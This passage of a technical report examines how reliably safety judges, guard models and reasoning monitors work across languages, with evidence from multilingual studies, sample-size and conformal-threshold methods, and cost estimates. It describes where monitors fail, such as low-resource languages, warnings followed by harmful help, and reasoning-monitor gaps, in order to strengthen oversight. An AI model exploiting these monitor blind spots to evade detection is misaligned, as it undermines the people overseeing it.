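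The English panel's mistakes also affected the final scores less than its F1 suggests. On the Korean prompts set in Korea, its task-level harm scores correlated with the human scores at 0.92, compared with 0.88 in English. For the main results, Lee and colleagues used a compromise panel with an F1 of at least 0.78 in every version. The human labels also indicated less harm in Korean for all five models checked, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

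### Six African languages

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on low-resource languages with *TukaBench*, a set of harmful prompts in seven African languages. For six of the languages, they sent 50 prompts per language to five models and collected 1,500 responses in total. Three native speakers per language labelled each response as harmful compliance, a refusal or a deflection (an off-target answer that neither helps nor refuses). The table shows how often each judge chose the same label as the majority of speakers.

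| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

These figures measure agreement without correcting for chance. They are not comparable with results for two labels, because three labels leave more room to disagree. The newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 in five languages and worse in Swahili. A developer who replaces an old judge with a stronger one should therefore recheck performance in each language.

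Akinode and colleagues suggest that Amharic's script itself lowers agreement, because agreement is lower for Amharic than for Igbo or Yoruba even though Amharic has more text available. With GPT-4.1, however, agreement for Amharic is less than a point below that for Igbo, which uses Latin letters. The study has no human labels for English, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the language and how much from the difficulty of telling a deflection from a refusal.

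### The same text in 25 languages

Another way to test a judge is to give it the same material in many languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu did this with five judges, including GPT-4o and the multilingual Aya Expanse, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Across 25 languages, agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, and was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved agreement.

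The tasks were translation, summarisation, question answering and following instructions, not safety judgement, so safety verdicts may be more stable. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by accepting every response.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, examined 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge to rate dialogue in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. In eight papers, the researchers reported no check at all, and in three of those eight they used judges to grade output in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

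The survey also describes earlier work on GPT-4 as a grader in nine languages. When people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended to give it a high score, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. In a safety test, this bias would make borderline responses look acceptable.

### The safety institutes' joint exercises

Government AI safety institutes have compared model judges with their own staff in two joint exercises. The first covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues wrote the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

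Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and the participating institutes then had people label the same responses. The judge and the people disagreed on these shares of responses:

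| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |

Resource level does not explain this order, since Japanese is at the top and Kiswahili is near the bottom. Differences between the annotators may explain some of it. Each institute labelled its own languages, usually with few annotators, and a strict team would disagree more often with a lenient judge. Cantonese also had an easier test because it included no jailbreak prompts, which produced the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them.

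The judge and human annotators most often disagreed because a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a named person's lock of hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

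A judge that disagrees with people on only 15% of responses can still miss most of the unacceptable ones. People rejected 15% of one model's responses and 26% of the other's, averaged over languages, so suppose that 20 of 100 responses are unacceptable. If all 15 disagreements are unacceptable responses that the judge accepted, it caught only 5 of the 20, and its kappa is 0.35. This is the worst case, and some of the disagreements were probably acceptable responses that the judge rejected.

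The network's follow-up, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks; Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the details in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The exercise covered nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. In each language, two agents attempted 156 tasks that involved fraud or could leak private information. Two judges then read the full record of what each agent had done. After feedback on the first exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so that the verdicts would not influence the annotators. The agreement between judges and annotators in the first exercise may therefore be too high.

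The UK AI Security Institute reported that the larger judge gave a different verdict from people on about 23% of tasks on average, and the smaller one, which officially supports only English, on about 28%. Depending on the language, the disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People passed about 35% of tasks overall, so a judge that failed every task would have had a disagreement rate of about 35%, which is close to both judges' rates in their worst languages.

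Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so an operator can't correct for leniency with the same adjustment in every language. Some errors, which were simpler to fix, arose because the judges had to decide whether each task was malicious. For example, they classed a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious, so France's institute wrote an alternative prompt that didn't ask the judges to decide this.

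### A policy in English and in Farsi

The language of a judge's instructions can also vary. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a test with 30 scenarios, each written in English and Farsi. Most were questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered them. Three guardrails, all language models working as judges, checked each answer against an English safety policy and again against the same policy in Farsi.

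Glider, one of the guardrails, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 37% to 53% of answers, depending on the model, when the policy was in a different language, which should make no difference. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict for 10% to 22% of answers. Glider ran only once with each policy, so some of its changes may be random variation rather than an effect of language. It also criticised answers for names and terms that did not appear in them.

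FlowJudge, the third guardrail, changed its score by two points in at most 3% of cases. It was stable partly because it gave almost everything a high score. The table compares its average scores (from 1 to 5) under the English policy with those given by a Farsi-speaking author of the study.

| Model | Human, English | Human, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
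| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The author rated all three models lower in Farsi than in English. But FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher in Farsi, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that those two models answered better in Farsi. The study had one annotator and 30 scenarios, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The findings also may not apply to Amharic or Yoruba, which have far less text on the web than Farsi.

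### Where agreement held up

Zhang and colleagues, who found several models least safe in English, got much better results from their judge, GPT-5.2. Two of the researchers graded 300 responses across ten languages, and GPT-5.2's verdicts matched theirs with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83, and 0.96 on English responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded a larger set of 9,450 responses, and the three judges agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75.

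The check is weaker for low-resource languages. Native speakers read the responses in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the graders used Google Translate for the remaining languages, including Swahili and Javanese. If Google Translate turned a garbled Swahili response into fluent English, the human grader and the judge could agree on a reading that a Swahili speaker would reject. Each language also had only 30 responses, too few to detect a moderate drop in agreement in any one language.

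Still, the result probably isn't just an artefact of translation. Responses to MultiJail's plain requests tend to be either short refusals or detailed help, and a judge needs only a basic grasp of a language to tell them apart. Aziz and colleagues' judge, which only had to recognise refusals, also agreed with people on more than 90% of audited examples. The low figures come from harder material: deflections in TukaBench, warnings followed by help in the institutes' first exercise, and long records of agents' actions in the second. A judge that passes a check on refusals may therefore misjudge partial compliance in the same language.

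### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, looking for signs that the model intends to deceive or misbehave. None of the studies discussed here measures such a monitor's error rates on reasoning in a low-resource language, though other studies may have.

The institutes' agent exercise comes closest. The judges' records included the agents' written reasoning before each use of a tool, and the judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. But the judges graded the whole record, so the result does not show how well they understood the reasoning. Some of the text was also not in the task's language. On Telugu tasks, one agent's output was in Telugu only about half the time.

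Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to read the reasoning of models that had refused a request in English or Korean but complied in the other language. Gemini found signs that the model had recognised the trick in the prompt in about 30% of cases where the model refused in English but complied in Korean, and in about 51% of cases where it refused in Korean but complied in English. A monitor that looks for such signs might therefore find fewer of them when Korean weakens a refusal. However, nobody checked Gemini's readings against a person's, and Gemini may have missed more of the signs in some cases than in others.

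A monitor calibrated in English might lose little reliability if the model it monitors reasons in English whatever the user's language. But if the model reasons in Amharic, the monitor has to understand Amharic at least as well as a judge does. Testing this would require recording which language the model reasoned in and having native speakers label the reasoning.

### How judge error changes a measured gap

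If p is the true share of unsafe responses, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, the test will report

measured rate = d·p + f·(1 − p)

A fall in d makes a language look safer than it is, and a rise in f makes it look less safe. The judge's errors can therefore shrink or reverse a real safety gap between languages, or create a false one.

Judge errors could widen or reverse the gap found in the MultiJail rerun. Lee and colleagues found unsafe rates of 22.2% in high-resource languages and 24.5% in low-resource ones, and they describe no human check of the judge for that test. If the judge's only error was missing a fifth of unsafe responses in the low-resource languages, the true rate there would be 30.6% (24.5 / 0.8), and the gap would be 8.4 points instead of 2.3. If its only error was instead flagging 5% of safe responses in those languages, the true rate would be 20.5%,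 slightly below the high-resource rate. Both error rates are invented, but neither is extreme compared with those in the studies above.

In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 labelled 15.8% of responses as harmful compliance in English and 17.2% in the African languages. This 1.4-point difference is hard to interpret because the judge and native speakers chose different labels for about a third of responses. The rise in deflections, from 6.1% in English to 20.1% in the African languages, is much larger, and native speakers also labelled many responses in Igbo and Amharic as deflections.

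Researchers who know d and f in a language can correct the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

If a judge flags 24.5% of responses as harmful, and it has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate of harmful responses is 26%. The detection and false alarm rates have to come from responses that speakers of the language have labelled, and they apply only to similar prompts and models. The correction is useful for a safety test, which needs only the overall rate, but it does not identify which verdicts were wrong. An operator who uses the judge to block live responses will still miss the same harmful ones.

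## What it takes to validate a monitor in one more language

Validating a monitor in another language means measuring its error rates on data in that language. A basic validation of one monitor in one language takes about 1,000 labelled prompts, which speakers of the language have to write or check. For most low-resource languages, public test sets supply only some of these prompts, and few of the sets measure false alarms properly.

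### The procedure

These steps suit a guard model or a probe that flags harmful prompts:

1. Collect harmful requests, ordinary harmless messages and hard negatives in the language. Ordinary messages alone are not enough, because English probes that were almost perfect against everyday prompts in Swahili did far worse against hard negatives.
2. Have native speakers write the prompts or correct machine translations, and have them label every prompt again in the new language.
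3. Add localised prompts, along with the slang, dialect and mixed-language text that people actually type.
4. Freeze the monitor. Record the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tokenizer and the current threshold.
5. Measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the current threshold, with separate false alarm rates for ordinary messages and hard negatives.
6. If the rates are unacceptable, divide the prompts at random into two parts, reset the threshold on one and measure both error rates on the other. Keep all versions of a prompt in the same part.
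7. Repeat the test whenever the model or the monitor changes.

If no threshold in step 6 makes both rates acceptable, the monitor itself needs to be improved. The test cases for a confidence score are answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and those for a judge model are responses that speakers of the language have graded.

A trained refusal has no threshold to reset, but refusals still need to be separated from other harmless responses, because a model may respond harmlessly when it has not understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* describes a simple check for this, asking the model to summarise the harmful request in English. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of requests written in English, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% of those written in four lower-resource languages.

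Step 3 matters because formal writing doesn't represent well what people type. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau.

Operators cannot keep every commercial monitor on a fixed version. Of the three classifiers that Yao and colleagues tested, Microsoft's and Perplexity's returned a dated version identifier with every response, but OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was a public beta with no version in its name. An operator who depends on such a service could rerun a small fixed set of prompts every week and repeat the full validation if the scores change.

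### When translation changes the right label

The request "Write a birthday card that calls my cousin a banana" is silly and harmless in English. Yong and colleagues explain that in South-East Asia, "banana" is also an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly given up their culture for a Western one ("yellow on the outside, white on the inside"). A word-for-word Malay translation would be accurate, but if the cousin is of Asian descent, it might be a request for an ethnic insult. If the test set keeps the label from the English prompt, a monitor that correctly flags the Malay prompt is scored as raising a false alarm.

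Translation can also change the correct label from harmless to harmful. Yong and colleagues mention a Chinese word that is literally a vulgar term for the penis but can also be used to praise someone very talented. A literal English translation would turn that compliment into an obscenity.

A few translation errors can ruin a measurement of a low false alarm rate. Suppose that 6 of 300 prompts labeled harmless became harmful in translation, and that the monitor detects 80% of harmful prompts. It will flag about five of the six, so its false alarm rate will appear to be 1.6% even if it raised no real false alarms.

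Speakers of the language can catch these errors if asked to look for them. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which describes a safety dataset for African languages, annotators checked Google Translate output for unnatural phrasing and for changes in whether a prompt was safe. LinguaSafe, a benchmark that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. This process cut the translation error rate from 36% to 3% in Malay and from 71% to 12% in Bengali. Not every translation error changes a label, but a 12% error rate is still high for a test meant to measure a false alarm rate near 1%.

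### How many prompts

Suppose a monitor flags none of n harmless prompts. Its true false alarm rate p could still be above zero, because a monitor with rate p raises no alarms on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If 300 prompts raise no alarms, the rate is therefore under 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is under 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts, also without an alarm. The same rule gives the bound of about 9% mentioned earlier for the 32 harmless examples that Aziz and colleagues used for calibration.

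Detection rates are usually well below 100%, so a margin of error is more useful for them than a bound. To measure a rate near p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of error of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 harmful prompts. The table gives sample sizes for several goals.

| Goal | Test prompts needed |
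|---|---|
| False alarm rate under 1%, no alarms in the test | 300 harmless |
| False alarm rate under 1%, one alarm in the test | 473 harmless |
| False alarm rate under 0.1%, no alarms in the test | 3,000 harmless |
| False alarm rate near 10% on hard negatives, within 4 points | 217 hard negatives |
| Detection rate near 80%, within 5 points | 246 harmful |
| Detection rate near 80%, within 2.5 points | 984 harmful |

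A basic test might use about 960 examples: 300 ordinary messages, 217 hard negatives, 246 harmful prompts and about 200 harmless prompts for resetting the threshold.

Three hundred prompts can be too few even for a monitor that meets the 1% goal. A monitor with an actual false alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 prompts, so the engineer would usually have to collect more prompts to show that it meets the goal.

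Comparing a monitor's detection rates in two languages takes more data than measuring its rate in one. With 246 harmful prompts in each language and detection rates near 80%, the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about 7 points if the two sets are independent, so a real drop from 80% to 75% could easily go unnoticed. Using translations of the same prompts in both languages narrows the margin, provided each prompt's label is still correct after translation.

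The formulas also require prompts to be independent. Three rewordings of one request tend to get the same verdict, so 100 requests in three wordings each provide less information than 300 separate requests. If the verdicts on rewordings correlate at 0.5, those 300 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Localised versions of a prompt are still useful because they test something different, but they add less precision than the same number of independent prompts would.

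### A conformal threshold for each language

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. For false alarms, it needs only a small change to the quantile rule described earlier. An engineer scores n harmless prompts in the language, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and puts the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

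where α is the tolerable false alarm rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 prompts and a tolerance of 5%, k is 96, so the threshold is the 96th-lowest score.

If the next harmless prompt comes from the same source as the 100 in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. It raises an alarm only if its score is above the 96th-lowest calibration score, which leaves 5 places out of 101, or a probability of 4.95%. This guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated monitor, but a tolerance of 5% needs at least 19 harmless calibration prompts, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999.

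The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Across sets of 100 prompts, the true false alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and it exceeds 9% for about one set in 20. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, the error the engineer calibrated for. A monitor that scores prompts at random can meet a 5% false alarm target by flagging 5% of all prompts, so someone still has to measure how many harmful prompts the monitor detects.

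Calibrating each language on its own data makes the guarantee hold in each language, not just on average over the pool. Vangala and Vangala tested this with text classifiers in African languages. The calibration score of an example is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. If q is the k-th lowest of these scores, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts alone when exactly one label remains and otherwise passes the text to a person. The target was to keep the correct label 90% of the time.

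On news articles in 16 languages, setting a separate threshold for each language brought every result to between 89.1% and 91.0%, including Somali, where the pooled threshold had reached only 77.5%. This made more work for people, because the system passed them 42.9% of Somali articles, up from 9.5%, though the share stayed under 5% for Amharic, Yoruba and chiShona. The study recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. With 20 examples the average result was on target, but results varied by 6 points from one random sample to another. They varied by 3 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 200. Those figures are very close to what the theory predicts.

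A pooled threshold can do badly when the classifier has never seen the language, as happened with Oromo and Tigrinya in a set of tweets. The system labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets by itself, and was correct on 33.8% and 37.6% of those, which is close to guessing among three possible labels. Separate thresholds for each language sent 96.8% of the Oromo tweets and 95.0% of the Tigrinya tweets to a person. That is the right outcome when the classifier can't handle a language, but it leaves very little of the labelling automated.

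The method depends on the calibration examples resembling the traffic. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated on one official part of the tweet collection and tested on another, the result in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. After they mixed the two parts at random, it returned to 90%. Prompts from a public benchmark may therefore give the wrong threshold for a live product. Attackers are a bigger problem. They change their wording until something gets through, so a conformal guarantee on the detection rate would not hold against them. The method also requires knowing the language of each message, and software that identifies languages is less reliable for low-resource ones.

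Some operators will want a stronger promise, such as 90% confidence that the error rate of this particular threshold is below the limit. Yao and colleagues tried a method that starts at a strict threshold of 0.99 and works downwards. It runs a statistical test on the accepted answers at each step, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With a limit of 5% errors, the first step needs at least 45 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are correct, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. The table shows how often the method found a threshold that passed, over 51 languages and 200 random samples.

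| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Without the test, thresholds fitted to a 5% error rate in each language produced more than 5% errors on new data between 49% and 62% of the time. This is expected because a threshold fitted exactly to the limit is about as likely to exceed it on new data as to stay below it. In Du and colleagues' study, 200 labels were nearly enough to bring accuracy to its target on average, which does not assure the same result in any one language.

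### Pooling related languages

An operator with 40 languages and a few dozen labels in each will want to pool the labels. Pooling reduces the number of labels needed to the extent that the monitor behaves similarly across the pooled languages, and the evidence suggests that language family is a poor predictor of this similarity.

The simplest statistical form is partial pooling, which pulls a language's measured rate towards the average of its group:

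estimate = w · own rate + (1 − w) · group average

w = τ² / (τ² + own rate · (1 − own rate) / n)

Here n is the number of prompts in the language and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across the group. Suppose a monitor detects 70% of harmful prompts on average in a group of languages, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and catches 12 of 25 harmful prompts in a new language. The measured rate of 48% and the group average get about equal weight, which gives an estimate of 59%. If it had caught 120 of 250, the estimate would be 50%. With little data, the formula reduces the average error over many languages, but it makes an unusually bad language look better than it is. *DEPART* (2026) fits a model of this kind to benchmark scores, where many combinations of language and benchmark had only one result.

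*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used results from other languages to predict the average difficulty of an unseen language to within 3.2 points, though it measured accuracy on mathematics problems, not the performance of a monitor. Features of the language explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% implied by its size and the language. An operator usually needs to know whether one particular monitor fails in one particular language, and pooling results across languages predicts this less well than it predicts a language's average difficulty.

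Thresholds can also follow a hierarchy. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrate a separate threshold for each group and subgroup. The system tries the most specific threshold first and falls back on the broader group's threshold if the subgroup has no reliable one or the answer does not pass it. They tested this on exam questions grouped by subject and difficulty. On one of the two exams, two of the three models never exceeded the error limit in 500 trials, although by the 3/n rule the true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

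The fallback would be risky if it were applied to languages instead of subjects. Without a Somali threshold, a Somali message would get the threshold for a wider group, and the tests on African news showed that this can be much worse for Somali than for the average language.

Validating a monitor in many languages at once also takes more data per language. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that all 20 languages are within their limits can use the Bonferroni correction, as Salem and colleagues do, and divide the 5% risk of error by 20. Showing that the false alarm rate in a language is under 1% then takes about 600 harmless prompts with no alarms, instead of 300.

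Studies of transfer give some idea which languages might share data. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to sort news by topic in the same 16 languages. With 25 labelled articles in the target language, adding the other 15 languages' training data raised F1 by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain had disappeared by 800 articles, and with the full training sets, pooling lowered F1 in 9 of the 16 languages.

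Topic classifiers trained on one language and tested on another closed only 13% of the gap, for the median language pair, between always guessing the most common topic and training in the test language. Transfer from Tigrinya to Amharic closed 68% of the gap, probably because the two share a script, and transfer from English to Nigerian Pidgin closed 92%, because they share vocabulary. Training on Hausa did not help in Somali or Oromo, although all three languages are Afroasiatic. These classifiers count short strings of letters, so monitors built on language models may transfer better.

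It is hard to predict how well a language model will transfer what it learns from examples in one language to another. In Aziz and colleagues' tests of probes, calibration examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others for Gemma but badly for Llama. Qwen was in between, with an average F1 of 0.79 in other languages and 0.84 in the same one. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of examples placed in a model's prompt, found that similarity between two languages did not predict how well examples in one helped with tasks in the other. Examples in the target language were the best choice only about 24% of the time. Bansal and Mishra grouped languages by a model's activations instead of by family, which may be a better basis. However, they used the groups to choose training languages and did not test whether languages in a group can share a threshold.

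Data pooled across languages is good enough for choosing a starting threshold and deciding which languages to test first, but operators should measure the error rates they rely on with data from the language itself.

### The supply of test data

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Low-resource languages were the main focus of 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks and 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks, so researchers evidently can collect such data when they set out to. Only 8 of the 37 benchmarks consisted entirely of material by native speakers. Large regions, including Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, remain mostly uncovered.

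Only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks measured false alarms systematically, and 7 did not address them at all. CSRT, one of the five, found that a type of filter that blocks statistically unusual text stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries. Dialect and mixed-language text get even less attention than false alarms, with 18 of the 27 benchmarks making no real provision for them.

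Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, and no safety benchmark got full marks for both native data and measuring false alarms. The scores are rough, since a second reviewer who checked a sample gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time. Still, an operator who needs both natively written prompts and a proper set of harmless controls will probably have to build at least one of them.

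Even a large dataset can have too few harmful examples in one language, or draw on too narrow a group of speakers. AfriHate has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, but in some of those languages fewer than 200 items count as hate speech, which is too few to measure a detection rate near 80% to within 5 points. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, about two-thirds of them from Egypt, so its results may not hold for Moroccan or Iraqi users.

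Research papers also provide little data. Yong and colleagues started with nearly 300 publications, but 28% were not about language model safety. Of the remaining 218, 169 covered only English. Many languages appear only in broad surveys. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. Averages over so many languages can hide a failure in one of them. In an older set of results that Yong and colleagues reanalysed, a model called Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. They recommend reporting the worst language as well as the average.

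*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) shows how much work one language takes. The dataset has 2,951 prompts in 11 categories, including self-harm, violence and radicalisation, all written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts average 8.7 tokens, kept short to resemble what a person might type into a chatbot. The writing instructions ruled out duplicates and prompts that fit more than one category, and a project manager checked every prompt against its category's definition. For researchers who do not read Albanian, the dataset includes English versions from Google Translate, which were not systematically corrected.

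With 200 to 395 prompts in each category, a developer could measure a detection rate near 80% to within 4 to 6 points per category, which is enough to find categories where the monitor is weak. But the developer would first have to decide whether the monitor should flag some of the prompts. Those on self-harm and health often take the point of view of a young or vulnerable person, who should get a supportive answer and not a block, and the vulgar language category includes anything with insults or profanity. The paper describes no set of harmless prompts, so a developer can't use the data to measure false alarms. All the prompts are in Standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that tests on them may underestimate the risk, because harmful slang often appears in dialect. A developer validating a monitor for Albanian would still have to collect ordinary messages, harmless messages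 that resemble harmful ones, and informal text in Gheg and Tosk, the two main dialects.

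## What per-language validation costs, and who requires it

Testing one monitor in 100 languages to a strict standard would cost a developer about $1.4 million at mid-range prices. The cost could range from $360,000 to $5.6 million, depending on prices and prompt lengths. Most of that would pay people to translate and label prompts. Few rules require this work. The closest requirement is in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language. The platforms' first standardised reports are patchy.

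### An estimate for 100 languages

The basic test described earlier uses 963 examples per language. A stricter test, which can show that the false alarm rate is under 0.1%, needs 3,000 harmless prompts and 246 harmful ones. That makes 3,246 prompts per language and about 325,000 for 100 languages, before any hard negatives. The cost in one language is

cost = N · (w·r + k·t·h / 60) · (1 + m)

where N is the number of prompts, w the words per prompt, r the price of translating a word, k the number of speakers who label each prompt, t the minutes each label takes, h the hourly pay, and m the share added for recruiting, training and settling disagreements. Prices vary widely by language and supplier, so all the inputs below are assumptions, which a developer should replace with real quotations.

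| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per prompt | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Translation, per word | $0.05 | $0.12 | $0.25 |
| Speakers labelling each prompt | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes per label | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hourly pay | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Added for management | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Cost per prompt** | $1.10 | $4.42 | $17.25 |
| **Strict test, one language** | $3,600 | $14,300 | $56,000 |
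| **Strict test, 100 languages** | $0.36 million | $1.43 million | $5.60 million |
| **Basic test, 100 languages** | $0.11 million | $0.43 million | $1.66 million |

In the low case, speakers only have to correct machine translations, while in the high case translators start from the English. In the middle case, translation makes up 71% of the cost before management, so shortening the prompts would save the most money.

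To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is under 0.1% in all 100 languages at once, the developer would need about 7,600 harmless prompts in each, which would raise the middle estimate to $3.5 million.

Using a language model to check the translations would cut the cost, but models are poor at detecting errors in text. Burkert and colleagues had linguists in 30 languages write sentences that test grammar rules English lacks, then asked more than 50 models which sentences contained mistakes. The best model reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the linguists picked the sentences that models found hardest and a safety label rarely depends on a vowel or suffix. Still, a model that tends to accept faulty text is a poor choice for finding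 mistranslations.

### Running costs

Once the prompts exist, running a monitor on them is cheap. A prompt of 20 English words takes about 24 tokens, or 45 at the median premium that Somide found for African languages. If a judge model reads each prompt with 1,000 tokens of instructions, at $1 per million tokens, running all 325,000 prompts costs about $340, or $380 if every language needs as many tokens as Amharic.

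High fertility matters more for live traffic, where operators and users pay for every message. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that users of non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange. The more recent tokenizer figures given earlier are even higher for some languages, including Amharic and Santali.

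A developer can test a guard or a probe with the same prompts at each model release, provided the prompts have stayed out of training data. Refusals and judge models are more expensive to recheck because each new model writes new responses, and speakers have to label some of them. If three speakers each spend two minutes per response on 300 responses, the labels cost $780 per language at the middle rates. That is $78,000 per release for 100 languages, or $312,000 a year for a developer with four releases a year.

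Reviewing alarms can cost far more than any of this. A language with 100,000 harmless messages a day and a 1% false alarm rate produces 1,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, native-speaking reviewers would need about 17 hours a day, which would cost roughly $122,000 a year. If the rate is high only because the monitor gives higher scores in that language, and a new threshold halves it, the operator saves $61,000 a year, over four times the cost of the strict test. On these assumptions, the savings would cover the test within a year in any language with more than about 24,000 messages a day.

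The reviewers may be hard to find at any price. X's transparency report lists 1,275 content moderators, of whom 1,117 have English as their primary language. Bulgarian and Italian are each the primary language of one moderator. Even counting secondary languages, X lists moderators for only 12 of the 24 official EU languages.

The cost of translating live messages into English before filtering them grows with traffic. Suppose a typical message takes 100 tokens in the original and 50 in English. Translating a million messages a day would cost about $11,000 a year with a small model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, or about $128,000 with a stronger model at $1 and $5. With the stronger model, a year of translation would cost more than the strict test in 100 languages once traffic passed about 11 million messages a day.

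### The cost of not checking

An operator saves money by skipping validation, but other people bear the consequences when the monitor misses harmful messages. In the earlier example of shifted scores, the detection rate fell from 64% to 33% at the English threshold. If a language has 100,000 messages a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the monitor misses 67 harmful messages a day instead of 36.

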